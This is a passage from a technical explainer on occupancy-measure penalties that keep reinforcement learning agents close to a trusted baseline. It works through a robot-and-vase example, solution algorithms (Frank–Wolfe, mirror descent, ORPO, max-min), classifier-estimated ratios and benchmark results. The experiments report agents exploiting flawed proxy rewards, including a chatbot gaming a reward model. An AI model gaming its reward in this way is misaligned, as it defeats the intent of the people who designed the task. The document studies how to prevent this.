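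If *fast* gets a share s, the score is 0.9s − 1.62s², which is highest at s ≈ 0.28. The occupancy measure becomes (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25) and the adjusted reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5). Being at Home now earns a bonus, because the robot spends less time there than the baseline does. The reward in Broken has halved, while the reward at Goal is unchanged because the robot hasn't been there yet. *Careful* earns 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.81 = 0.86 on this reward and *fast* earns 0.5, so *careful* is added next.

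The table continues the calculation, with the best share chosen at each step. The middle columns give the adjusted return, which is a policy's return under the current adjusted reward.

| Steps taken | Shares of *wait*, *careful*, *fast* | *Wait* | *Careful* | *Fast* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72, 0, 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.153 |
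| 3 | 0.64, 0.14, 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.155 |
| Optimum | 0.64, 0.17, 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.155 |

At the optimum, all three policies earn the same amount, about 0.65. If one earned more, giving it a slightly larger share would raise the score.

We can also use the adjusted returns to decide when to stop. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the best possible score exceeds the current one by at most the difference between the best policy's adjusted return and the mixture's. After two steps these returns are 0.70 and 0.67, so the shortfall is at most 0.03, and its actual value is 0.002.

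Hazan and colleagues use a small fixed share at every step instead. They prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best score is roughly proportional to 1/ε, even if the planner and the occupancy estimates are slightly off. Because the constants are conservative, their theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 for this house only after about 15,000 rounds. A more thorough variant, fully corrective Frank–Wolfe, recomputes the best mixture of all the policies found so far. It would finish here after two steps, because by then it has all three policies. Zahavy and colleagues note that this variant's error shrinks geometrically when the objective is smooth and strongly curved.

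The proofs assume that the slope never changes abruptly. KL violates this because its slope, ln(μ/μ0), goes to minus infinity as the agent's time in a state goes to zero. Any state the mixture has not yet visited would therefore have an infinite adjusted reward. Hazan and colleagues address the same problem with entropy by adding a small constant inside the logarithm. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the number of states and with 1/ε².

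### A game between a policy player and a cost player

Zahavy and colleagues show that Frank–Wolfe is one way of playing a two-player game. Let f(μ) be the quantity to minimise, here the penalty minus the return. Its Fenchel conjugate is

$$f^*(c)=\max_y\;\big(c\cdot y-f(y)\big)$$

Geometrically, the conjugate f*(c) is the distance a line through the origin with slope c has to move down until it just touches the graph of f from below. For f(y) = y², the line touches the graph at y = c/2 and the distance is c²/4.

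A convex function is at every point equal to the highest of its tangents, so f(μ) is the maximum over c of c·μ − f*(c). Minimising f therefore becomes

$$\min_\mu\,\max_c\;\big(c\cdot\mu-f^*(c)\big)$$

The policy player chooses μ, and the cost player chooses c, a cost for each state-action pair. When c is fixed, f*(c) is constant, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −c.

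With squared distance and λ = 1, c can be written as a charge g on each state minus the task reward r. The policy player's score is then

$$\min_g\;\Big(r\cdot\mu-g\cdot(\mu-\mu_0)+\tfrac14\textstyle\sum_s g(s)^2\Big)$$

The agent loses g(s) per unit of time it spends in state s beyond the baseline's, and gains g(s) per unit below it. The last term is in the agent's favour, which stops the cost player from making g arbitrarily large. The agent's net loss is largest when g = 2(μ − μ0), where it equals the squared distance. By the minimax theorem, the value of this game is 0.155 whichever player moves first.

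The algorithm plays the game for K rounds:

1. The cost player picks a cost vector based on all the occupancy measures so far.
2. The policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on the negative of that vector and returns a policy with its occupancy measure.
3. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average of the K occupancy measures.

Zahavy and colleagues show that the average misses the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did per round than if it had made the best single choice in hindsight every time. With standard methods, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds.

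The simplest cost player is "follow the leader", which picks the costs that would have done best against all previous rounds. These costs are the gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. If the policy player then finds the best policy for those costs, the algorithm is Frank–Wolfe. The policy player can instead make one learning update per round, which avoids solving a whole reinforcement learning problem each time. The game can also include the hard limit from the previous section, D(μ, μ0) ≤ ε, by having the cost player set the penalty weight too.

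### Why a fixed reward can't replace the penalty

Training the robot only on the algorithm's final adjusted reward may not produce the optimal mixture. At the optimum this reward is (0.65, −0.03, 0.73, 0.65), and all three policies tie on it. The robot could therefore learn to use *fast* alone, which breaks the vase in every run and scores −0.72 on the penalised objective, whereas the mixture scores 0.155.

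No other fixed reward would do better. The return of a mixture is the average of the returns of its policies, so a mixture can be optimal only if all of its policies tie, and then each is optimal by itself. The robot's house thus illustrates the result by Zahavy and colleagues about fixed rewards. Raising the reward in Broken by only 0.001 would also break the tie and make *fast* the only optimal policy.

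An agent that plans once and then follows the adjusted reward, as in the two-room example, must therefore also keep to its planned policy. For the same reason, the last policy that Frank–Wolfe finds may be poor. Each round returns a corner of the polytope, and only the average of these corners converges.

The designer can deploy the solution as a mixture, drawing one of the three policies before each run, or convert it into a single randomised policy. Each step at Home, the single policy does nothing with probability 94.6%, enters the Corridor with probability 2.5% and takes the shortcut with probability 2.9%. As with the existing controller, the two versions have the same occupancy measure but different accident rates. The mixture breaks the vase in 19% of runs and the single policy eventually breaks it in 53%, so the mixture is the better choice for a designer who cares whether the vase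 ever breaks.

### Mirror descent

Frank–Wolfe jumps to a corner at every round and relies on averaging to correct for it. Mirror descent takes smaller steps instead:

$$\mu_{k+1}=\arg\max_\mu\;\Big(w_k\cdot\mu-\tfrac1\eta B(\mu,\mu_k)\Big)$$

Here w_k is the adjusted reward at the current measure μ_k, B is a Bregman divergence and η is the step size. The penalty D may also be a Bregman divergence, but it measures the distance from the baseline μ0 and determines which policy is best. B measures the distance from the previous iterate and drops to zero once the iterations settle. The optimum therefore depends on λ but not on η, which only affects how the algorithm reaches it. An algorithm with B but no D limits the size of each step, but after many steps it can still end up arbitrarily far from a trusted policy.

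In the robot's house, mirror descent can directly update the shares of the three policies, with KL as B. Each step multiplies a policy's share by exp(η × its adjusted return) and rescales the shares to sum to 1. Starting from equal shares with η = 1, the shares of *wait*, *careful* and *fast* become (0.51, 0.25, 0.25), then (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), then (0.61, 0.19, 0.20). All three move towards the optimum. A policy whose share starts at zero stays there, so every policy needs a positive starting share.

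In general, a mirror descent step can end outside the polytope, and projecting back onto it is expensive. Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, avoid this by using the visit-weighted KL as B. The new policy then has a formula:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,Q_k(s,a)\big)$$

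Q_k(s, a) is the adjusted reward the agent can still collect after taking action a in state s, minus a penalty for changing its policy at later steps. The algorithm computes it backwards from the last step of a fixed-length episode. After K rounds, the best policy found is within a multiple of 1/√K of the optimum, and the multiple is larger when the starting policy is far from the optimal one. This guarantee covers a single policy, unlike the one for the game, so the designer doesn't need to deploy a mixture.

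Milosevic and Scherf point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action under the best policy, cannot be applied directly. It finds the best policy for a fixed reward, and the penalised problem has no such reward. Belomestny and colleagues note that methods that gradually adjust one policy can still reach the global optimum under suitable assumptions, because of hidden convexity. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends one such policy update to general concave objectives.

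### When the agent runs only once

An occupancy measure is an average over unlimited runs, but the owner of a house may see only one. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that research on convex objectives had overlooked this difference. It doesn't matter for a linear reward, because the average return of single runs equals the return computed from their average occupancy. But the average of a convex penalty over single runs is at least as large as the penalty computed from their average occupancy, and usually larger.

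The optimal mixture in the robot's house has a penalty of 0.155, but no single run has that penalty. A run of *wait* has a penalty of 0, a run of *careful* 1.47 and a run of *fast* 1.62. If the penalty is instead averaged over single runs, it is 0.56 and the mixture scores −0.25, which is worse than doing nothing. The mixture's average occupancy is close to the baseline only because idle runs outnumber those in which the robot goes far from it.

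Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that with discounting it generally doesn't. They give a lower bound on the gap, which for squared distance is exact:

$$\text{average penalty over } K \text{ runs}=D(\mu,\mu_0)+\frac1K\sum_s\text{variance of one run's time in } s$$

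The left side is the expected penalty when the occupancy measure is computed from K runs. In the example, the variances add up to 0.41, so the expected penalty is 0.56 for one robot, 0.20 for a fleet of ten and 0.16 for a fleet of a hundred. The penalised objective makes more sense for a company with thousands of robots than for someone with one.

Without discounting, the gap disappears if each policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, however the run begins. Irreversible side effects usually prevent this. For example, a run that ends beside a broken vase and one that ends at Goal stay in different states, so their long-run state frequencies differ.

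#### Penalising each run separately

One fix is to apply the penalty to each run and then average, but this changes which policies can be optimal. Santos, Sardinha and Melo prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) that a policy using the same rule at every step can do worse than one that depends on the time step, which can do worse than one that depends on the whole history.

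Penalising single runs removes the averaging but not the faults of squared distance or discounting. In the house, for example, with squared distance from the no-op baseline and λ = 1, the best plan for a single run is to do nothing for twelve steps and then take the shortcut, which scores 0.125. Taking the safe route after the same delay scores 0.111. So in every run the robot stays near the baseline by waiting, and then breaks the vase.

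Applying the penalty to each run also works badly when the reference policy varies from run to run. The existing controller has zero KL divergence from its own occupancy measure, but its individual runs diverge from it because none of them divides its time the way the average does. The controller would therefore incur an average penalty of 0.57 without changing its behaviour, while *Careful*, which does the same thing every time, would incur only 0.47.

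The per-run problem is also much harder to solve. Mutti and colleagues turn it into an ordinary problem by making the whole history part of the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four states and twelve steps, there can be about 17 million sequences of states. They tested the approach in very small environments. In one, the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The agent with a memory matched these proportions in every run, while the best policy for the average objective sometimes missed them by chance.

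Santos and colleagues reduce the history to the current state and the occupancy built up so far. They then choose each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, and this method outperformed their baselines across several tasks. The approach makes longer runs feasible, but the agent has to plan while it acts and needs a good simulator.

A direct penalty on breaking the vase avoids these problems, because it is linear and its expected value per run doesn't depend on the number of runs.

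### Unknown dynamics and changing objectives

So far the transition probabilities have been known. If the agent must learn them, the main concern is the number of steps it spends in the environment. Zahavy and colleagues show that reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³ if the agent solves each round's problem from scratch, and to 1/ε² if it makes a single learning update per round. Both results assume that the cost player is given the agent's exact occupancy measure. If the agent instead estimates it from fresh runs every round, the total is again proportional to 1/ε³. They conjecture that an agent could keep the 1/ε² rate by learning a model of the environment and reusing old data.

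Later work supports the conjecture. The 2024 algorithm by Marin Moreno and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the dynamics except for random outside influences, which it had to learn. An energy company, for example, might know how a water heater cools but not when people will shower. In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with no knowledge of the transitions, and the objective may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, which would cover an owner who changes the task or the baseline every day.

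After each episode, the agent updates its estimate of the transition probabilities from its counts of observed transitions. It then computes the gradient of the objective it has just seen, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and takes a mirror descent step. The total regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The bonus is essential to the proof because without it the agent might never discover a good route. The average regret also shrinks in a harder version where the agent sees only its overall score and not the objective, but this result requires stronger assumptions.

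These methods keep separate counts for every state and action. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* avoids this in environments whose transitions depend linearly on known features. Its most efficient version reuses data from earlier policies. Apart from an error that depends on how well the allowed policies can represent the updates, it needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary rewards. Squared distance satisfies the assumptions unchanged, but KL again needs a small constant inside the logarithm. The guarantee is for a policy chosen at random from all those the agent tried, so a single deployment can still go badly.

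The exploration bonus is a problem for low-impact agents because it is largest for actions the agent has never tried. In the robot's house, these include the shortcut, so the agent learns that the shortcut breaks the vase by taking it. A regret bound allows this because a few early accidents add little to the average loss over many episodes. The bounds therefore suit an agent that learns in a simulator, where accidents do no harm, better than one that learns in somebody's home.

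## Training from samples with neural networks

An insulin controller observes a history of continuous glucose readings and doses that almost never repeats, so counting visits to each state gives a poor estimate of μ. For KL and chi-squared, however, the adjusted reward depends on μ and μ0 only through their ratio, which a neural network can estimate from samples of the two policies' behaviour.

### A classifier that estimates the ratio

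The designer records steps from the agent's runs and from the baseline's, then trains a network to tell which policy each step came from. For each state-action pair, the network outputs a number d, which is positive if the pair looks like the agent's and negative if it looks like the baseline's. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\big[\ln(1+e^{d})\big]$$

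A single pair contributes μ ln(1 + e^(−d)) + μ0 ln(1 + e^d). Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives μ0e^d = μ, so the best possible output is

$$d(s,a)=\ln\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Suppose the robot follows *fast*, the baseline is the existing controller, and the classifier takes only states as input. In equal-sized samples, Broken appears a hundred times as often among the robot's states as among the controller's, so the best output for Broken is ln 100, or about 4.6. The best output for Home is ln(0.1/0.55), or about −1.7. The loss must weight step t of each run by γ^t, because otherwise the classifier compares undiscounted time in each state.

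Ho and Ermon used this technique in 2016 to train imitators that match an expert's occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to compute penalties and checked it in the glucose simulator, where the classifier's output was close to the exact log-ratio. A language model that answers a single prompt needs no classifier, because the ratio can be computed directly from the probabilities that it and the baseline model assign to the response.

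### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

For a penalty of λ√χ², the slope with respect to μ(s, a) is λ times the ratio μ/μ0, divided by √χ². Replacing the ratio with e^d gives the adjusted reward

$$r'(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\big(e^{d(s,a)}-1\big)$$

where r̃ is the proxy reward and χ̂² is the average of e^d − 1 over the agent's own steps. Subtracting 1 shifts every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best when runs never end. For a KL penalty, the adjusted reward is simply r̃ − λd.

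With λ = 0.18 and an exact classifier, a robot that follows *fast* gets an adjusted reward of −0.89 in Broken and 0.02 at Home under the square root of chi-squared, and 0.17 in Broken and 0.31 at Home under KL. Under both penalties, the next update makes the shortcut less attractive.

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Each round has six steps:

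1. Run the current policy and store its runs.
2. Run the baseline policy the same number of times.
3. Train the classifier on both sets of runs.
4. Estimate χ² from the classifier's outputs on the agent's steps.
5. Replace each stored proxy reward with the adjusted reward.
6. Update the policy on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy a little at a time.

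The classifier was a network with two layers of 256 units, and the same design worked in all four environments that needed one. In the three larger environments, the agent started as a copy of the baseline policy. This saves training time, but it means χ² starts close to zero. Because the adjusted reward divides by the square root of χ², small errors in the classifier can then produce very large penalties.

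Laidlaw and colleagues needed two safeguards. They limited the size of the penalty term at each step, and they left out the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the limit, training stopped with numerical errors. Making it ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

The order of the steps mattered more. Training the classifier after the policy update instead of before it meant that the rewards relied on a classifier fitted to the previous policy. This made results slightly worse in most environments and much more variable between training runs in the pandemic simulator.

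The limit also weakens the theory, because the penalty for visiting a state that the baseline never visits then has a fixed maximum instead of being infinite. In the pandemic simulator, this maximum was 0.1 per step, slightly more than the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08. An exploit that raised the proxy reward by more than 0.1 per step could outweigh the penalty, however unusual the exploit was.

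### When the classifier is undertrained

A classifier that has not finished learning gives outputs too close to zero. The table shows how the robot's rewards under the square root of chi-squared change if every output is half its correct value.

| State | True ratio | Estimated ratio | Adjusted reward, exact | Adjusted reward, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
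| Broken | 100 | 10 | −0.89 | 0.43 |

The robot now earns more in Broken than at Home. The estimate of χ² is also too low, which raises the penalty per unit of ratio, but not enough to compensate.

The error is worst in states the baseline never visits. There the correct output is infinite, and training increases d more and more slowly as d grows. If the classifier had a separate output for each state and learned by plain gradient descent, the estimated ratio e^d would grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The penalty for entering these states would then depend mostly on how long the designer trained the classifier.

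Liu and colleagues found signs of this in the original ORPO code, which updates the classifier only a few times per round. In the traffic simulator, the classifier's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A classifier that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. Even the best possible classifier would have this loss if the two policies behaved identically, but when Liu and colleagues trained the classifier for longer in their own runs, its loss fell below 0.2 within a round.

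They addressed this by training the classifier much longer in each round, with a retuned learning rate. In the traffic simulator, this cut the share of time that ORPO's agent spent in states unseen under the baseline from about 0.04% to 0.02%. They counted a state as unseen when the classifier's output diverged to infinity, so the measurement depends on the same classifier. They found no unseen states for any policy in the glucose and pandemic simulators, but note that the classifier may have failed to detect them.

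A low training loss can also be misleading. A network trained for many passes over one batch can memorise which steps came from which policy, and then estimate large ratios even where the two policies behave alike. Only the loss on held-out steps can rule this out.

### The max-min algorithm

Liu and colleagues also replaced the objective with the worst-case return from the discussion of penalty weights. For a given policy, the worst reward that still has correlation ρ with the proxy has a formula:

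$$r_{\text{worst}}=\rho\,\hat r-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{e^{d}-1-g\,\hat r}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}$$

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and g is the agent's average of r̂. The first term is the part of the reward that the proxy predicts. The second term lowers the reward in states that the agent visits more often than their proxy reward would explain.

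For a robot that follows *fast*, r̂ is −0.83 at Home and in the Corridor, and 1.21 at Goal and in Broken; g is 1.01 and χ² is 89. With ρ = 0.93, the worst reward is about 1.2 at Goal, −0.8 at Home and −2.7 in Broken. This reward penalises broken vases, although the formula contains no information about vases. The penalty arises because the robot spends far more time in Broken than the controller does.

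The algorithm first estimates the proxy's mean and variance from baseline runs. Then, in each round, it collects runs of the current policy, trains the classifier, estimates χ² and g, and updates the policy with PPO. In small discrete environments, it counts visits instead of training a classifier. Squaring a noisy estimate of g would overestimate g² on average, so the algorithm multiplies averages from two independent batches so that the errors cancel in expectation.

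The version for rewards built from known features trains a classifier to estimate the inverse ratio, μ0/μ, and solves numerically for the worst feature weights in each round. These weights show a designer which features the current policy is most vulnerable to, but they may not converge, and in the pandemic simulator they fluctuated throughout training. The method also needs a baseline whose behaviour varies enough to separate the effects of the features.

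### How accurate is the ratio?

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's average error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\big|\hat L-L\big|\;\le\;C\left(\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2}$$

L is the true ratio, L̂ = e^d is the estimate, and n is the size of the smaller of the two samples. M is the number of functions in a finite set that approximates everything the classifier can represent, and κ measures how coarse the approximation is. When κ is negligible, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

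The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that the network can represent the true ratio, that training finds the best fit, and that all ratios lie between two fixed positive numbers. The last assumption excludes states that only one of the two policies visits, which are where undertraining does the most harm. The constant C is so large that, if ratios can range from 0.01 to 100, the theorem guarantees an average error below 0.1 only after more than 10²⁸ samples.

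The average is also over the baseline's visits. If the classifier estimates the ratio in Broken as 50 instead of 100, the average error rises by only 0.45, because the controller spends 0.9% of its time there. An error in a state that the controller never visits adds nothing. The theorem is useful for seeing how the error scales, but it gives almost no assurance about rare states.

### Policy gradients for general objectives

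ORPO and the max-min algorithm both treat the adjusted reward as fixed during each update, even though it changes with the policy. The chain rule justifies this. Let F be any smooth function of the occupancy measure and θ the parameters of the policy. Then

$$\nabla_\theta F(\mu_\theta)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{s,a}\mu_\theta(s,a)\,w(s,a),\qquad w=\nabla F(\mu_\theta)\ \text{held fixed}$$

The right side is the gradient of an ordinary return with reward w. Standard policy gradient methods estimate this gradient and use it to make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The designer can therefore compute w from the current runs, take one policy gradient step, and recompute w.

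*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* uses the same batch of runs to estimate w and to take the step. This introduces a bias because the errors in w and in the gradient come from the same runs, but the paper proves that larger batches make the bias as small as needed.

### Hidden convexity

Gradient ascent could still lead to a poor local optimum, because the objective isn't concave in θ. Suppose the robot chooses only between waiting and the shortcut, and θ is the log-odds of taking the shortcut at each step. Its time in Broken is 0.9/(1 + 0.1e^(−θ)), an S-shaped curve, so even the ordinary return is neither convex nor concave in θ. But raising θ moves the occupancy measure along a straight line from *wait* to *fast*, and the penalised objective is concave along that line.

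This hidden convexity rules out poor local optima. Suppose the current policy scores Δ less than the best one. Moving its occupancy measure a small fraction ε of the way towards the best measure raises the score by at least εΔ, because the objective is concave in μ. If a change in θ of size at most cε produces this new measure, the score rises at a rate of at least Δ/c in that direction. The gradient can therefore be zero only if Δ is zero.

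The argument holds only if every nearby occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one nearby parameter setting and c is finite. In the example, c grows without limit as the robot's probability of taking the shortcut approaches 1, because the S-shaped curve flattens out. Proofs therefore restrict θ to a bounded range, which excludes deterministic policies but allows policies arbitrarily close to them.

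Zhang and colleagues proved global convergence for general objectives in small environments. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) extends such results to a penalised objective. Its agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible and incurs a penalty of β times the square of its excess over a limit. The limit can apply to the KL divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from that of a reference policy.

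For a fixed β, the paper proves that the last policy comes within ε of the best penalised score after a number of runs that grows roughly as 1/ε³. Respecting the limit to within ε requires a larger β, and the number of runs then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many runs. The guarantee for the last policy matters in practice because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their behaviour.

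The proof relies on convexity and smoothness, so it should carry over to a low-impact objective with squared distance. Entropy again needs a small constant inside the logarithm. The square root of chi-squared is not differentiable at μ = μ0, where ORPO often starts.

### What neural networks break

The paper verifies its assumptions for policies with separate parameters for every state and action, in environments where a run can start in any state. The robot's house is not such an environment, because every run starts at Home.

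In a neural network with ReLU units, a common type, slightly increasing the weights into a unit and decreasing the weights out of it to match leaves the policy unchanged. Infinitely many nearby parameter settings therefore give the same occupancy measure. This violates the one-to-one assumption, but that alone may be harmless, because the argument only needs one short route to a better measure. A network too small to represent the better policies is a more serious problem, because such a route may not exist.

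For large state spaces, the 2026 guarantees are weaker. Liu and colleagues prove that the max-min algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero, but this need not be the best policy. The squared gradient is bounded by terms that shrink as the number of rounds, the batch size and the fourth root of n grow. Their smoothness calculation also treats as constant some quantities that change with the policy. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives stronger guarantees, but only where transitions depend linearly on known features.

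The experiments in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* go further than the proofs. They use continuous environments and replace visit counts with a fitted probability density. In one experiment, an agent had to explore while staying within a KL limit of a reference policy that always headed for the centre of the space. As the limit rose, the agent covered the space more evenly, as intended.

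In another task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without letting the cart travel too far. Late in training, 94% of the saved policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01. A method that adjusts the penalty weight during training kept overshooting, and 53% of its policies stayed within that margin. Setting β too high mainly slowed training. In a gridworld, raising it from 0.005 to 100 increased the number of training rounds from about 2,200 to 10,000.

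### Practical choices

The table gives the settings used in Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. A pass is one sweep through the round's data. The last two rows show the extra resources needed to train the classifier longer.

| | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per round | 40,000 | 100,000 | 3,860 | 3,000 |
| Rounds | 250 | 500 | 260 | 500 |
| Classifier passes per round, longer training | 200 | 20 | 15 | none (visit counts) |
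| Hours, original ORPO | 5 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Hours, longer training | 10 | 37 | 19 | 1 |

*Baseline samples.* The number of runs matters more than the number of steps, because steps within a run are strongly correlated. A batch of 100 runs of the robot's controller may contain thousands of steps, yet there is a 37% chance that the vase breaks in none of the runs. If so, the classifier treats Broken as a state the baseline never visits. The baseline policy doesn't change, so a designer can keep its runs from earlier rounds and add to them, whereas the agent's runs go out of date as soon as its policy changes.

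The classifier should be refitted in every round, before the policy update. Liu and colleagues stopped training it early in the glucose and pandemic simulators, where further passes took time and barely lowered the loss. To check for undertraining with little extra compute, one can train a fresh classifier for much longer every few dozen rounds. If its loss on held-out steps is clearly lower, the regular classifier is undertrained.

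A designer should log the proxy return and the estimated divergence separately, since their combination can look steady while both grow. They should also record how often the penalty term reaches its limit, because beyond that point more unusual behaviour doesn't increase the penalty. For the max-min algorithm, an estimate of χ² below g² indicates an error, because the true value can't be that low.

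It also helps to log the average of e^d over the baseline's steps. With exact ratios, this average equals 1 minus the share of time the agent spends in states the baseline never visits. For the undertrained classifier in the robot's house it would be about 0.32, which would be a clear warning even to a designer who didn't know the true ratios.

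## Testing the trained agent

The main evidence on occupancy penalties comes from five simulated tasks in which the training reward is wrong in a known way. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on this proxy reward, with and without penalties, and scored them on a true reward withheld from training.

### Five tasks with a flawed reward

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
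| Traffic: drive a few of the cars where a ramp joins a highway | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human drivers |
| Pandemic: set the level of lockdown | Leaves out political cost | Includes political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose: choose insulin doses | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Risk to the patient's health | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
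| Chatbot: answer one prompt | Score from a small reward model (70 million parameters) | Score from a larger one (8 billion) | A fine-tuned language model |
| Tomato gridworld: water plants | Plants that look watered | Plants that are watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added |

The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs. For each kind of penalty, it shows the result for the better of the KL and chi-squared versions.

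| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same as action | not tried |
| Tomato | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

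Every agent did far worse than its reference policy when trained without a penalty, and better than it when trained with an occupancy penalty. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed only 21%, probably because good lockdown policies are quite unlike the ones governments used. Action penalties worked nearly as well in the traffic task, but produced no measurable improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

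The last column is not an upper bound on performance. In the tomato gridworld, the agent trained on the true reward did worse than the penalised agent, so it can't have found the best policy. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward is a neural network, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that an agent could exploit it too.

A median can also hide a failed run. When the KL penalty compared only states, the median in traffic was a respectable −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6 thousand. Four good runs and one as bad as training without a penalty would produce almost exactly that spread. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues asked another language model to compare each trained chatbot's answers with the reference model's. With the KL penalty, the trained chatbot won a median of 51.5% of comparisons, but in one run it won only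 12%. With the chi-squared penalty, it won between 52% and 54% in every run.

### How much did choosing the weight matter?

Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven or more weights for most penalties and reported the one with the highest true reward, but a designer couldn't choose a weight that way.

The full results weaken this objection somewhat. In all four tasks other than the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did best at λ = 0.2σ̃, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The formula λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²) gives this weight when the correlation ρ is 0.98. A designer who used this weight in all four tasks, with a penalty comparing state-action pairs, would have matched the best scores in traffic, glucose and tomato watering, and got −12.18 in the pandemic task, about the same as the reference policy. But this pattern is visible only in hindsight, and only four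 tasks show it. It also depends on what the penalty compares, since a penalty on states alone at the same weight gave a median of −42 thousand in traffic.

Penalty weights far above or below the best one did harm. In the glucose task, the strict weight λ = σ̃ gave a median reward of −113 thousand, much worse than the reference policy's −73 thousand. An exact optimiser would have kept the reference policy at that weight, so the training was at fault. A designer who starts with a strict penalty and loosens it therefore can't assume that the strict end is safe. In the tomato gridworld, the two weakest chi-squared penalties on occupancy gave true rewards of about 0.6, compared with 2.35 for no penalty.

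### The 2026 retest

Liu and colleagues repeated the five tasks with their own reference policies, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They compared ORPO, the original algorithm, with a version whose classifier trained for longer and with their own max-min method. The true rewards were:

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer classifier training | Max-min |
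|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | not needed | 16.32 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

ORPO beat the reference policy in four tasks and did worse in the pandemic one, where longer classifier training fixed the problem. In traffic and tomato watering, longer training lowered the true reward. A more accurate classifier brings the penalty closer to the one in the theory, but the theoretical guarantee covers every reward that fits the assumed correlation, so a closer match doesn't necessarily improve the score on the particular true reward in the simulator.

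Liu and colleagues therefore also computed each agent's worst-case return over all such rewards. In the table below, the reference policy scores 0 and the unit is one standard deviation of the true reward under that policy.

| Task | ORPO | ORPO, longer classifier training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
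| Chatbot | −1.8 | not needed | −0.1 |
| Tomato | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |

By this measure, longer classifier training helped in every task. The max-min method's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its agents are trained on this same score.

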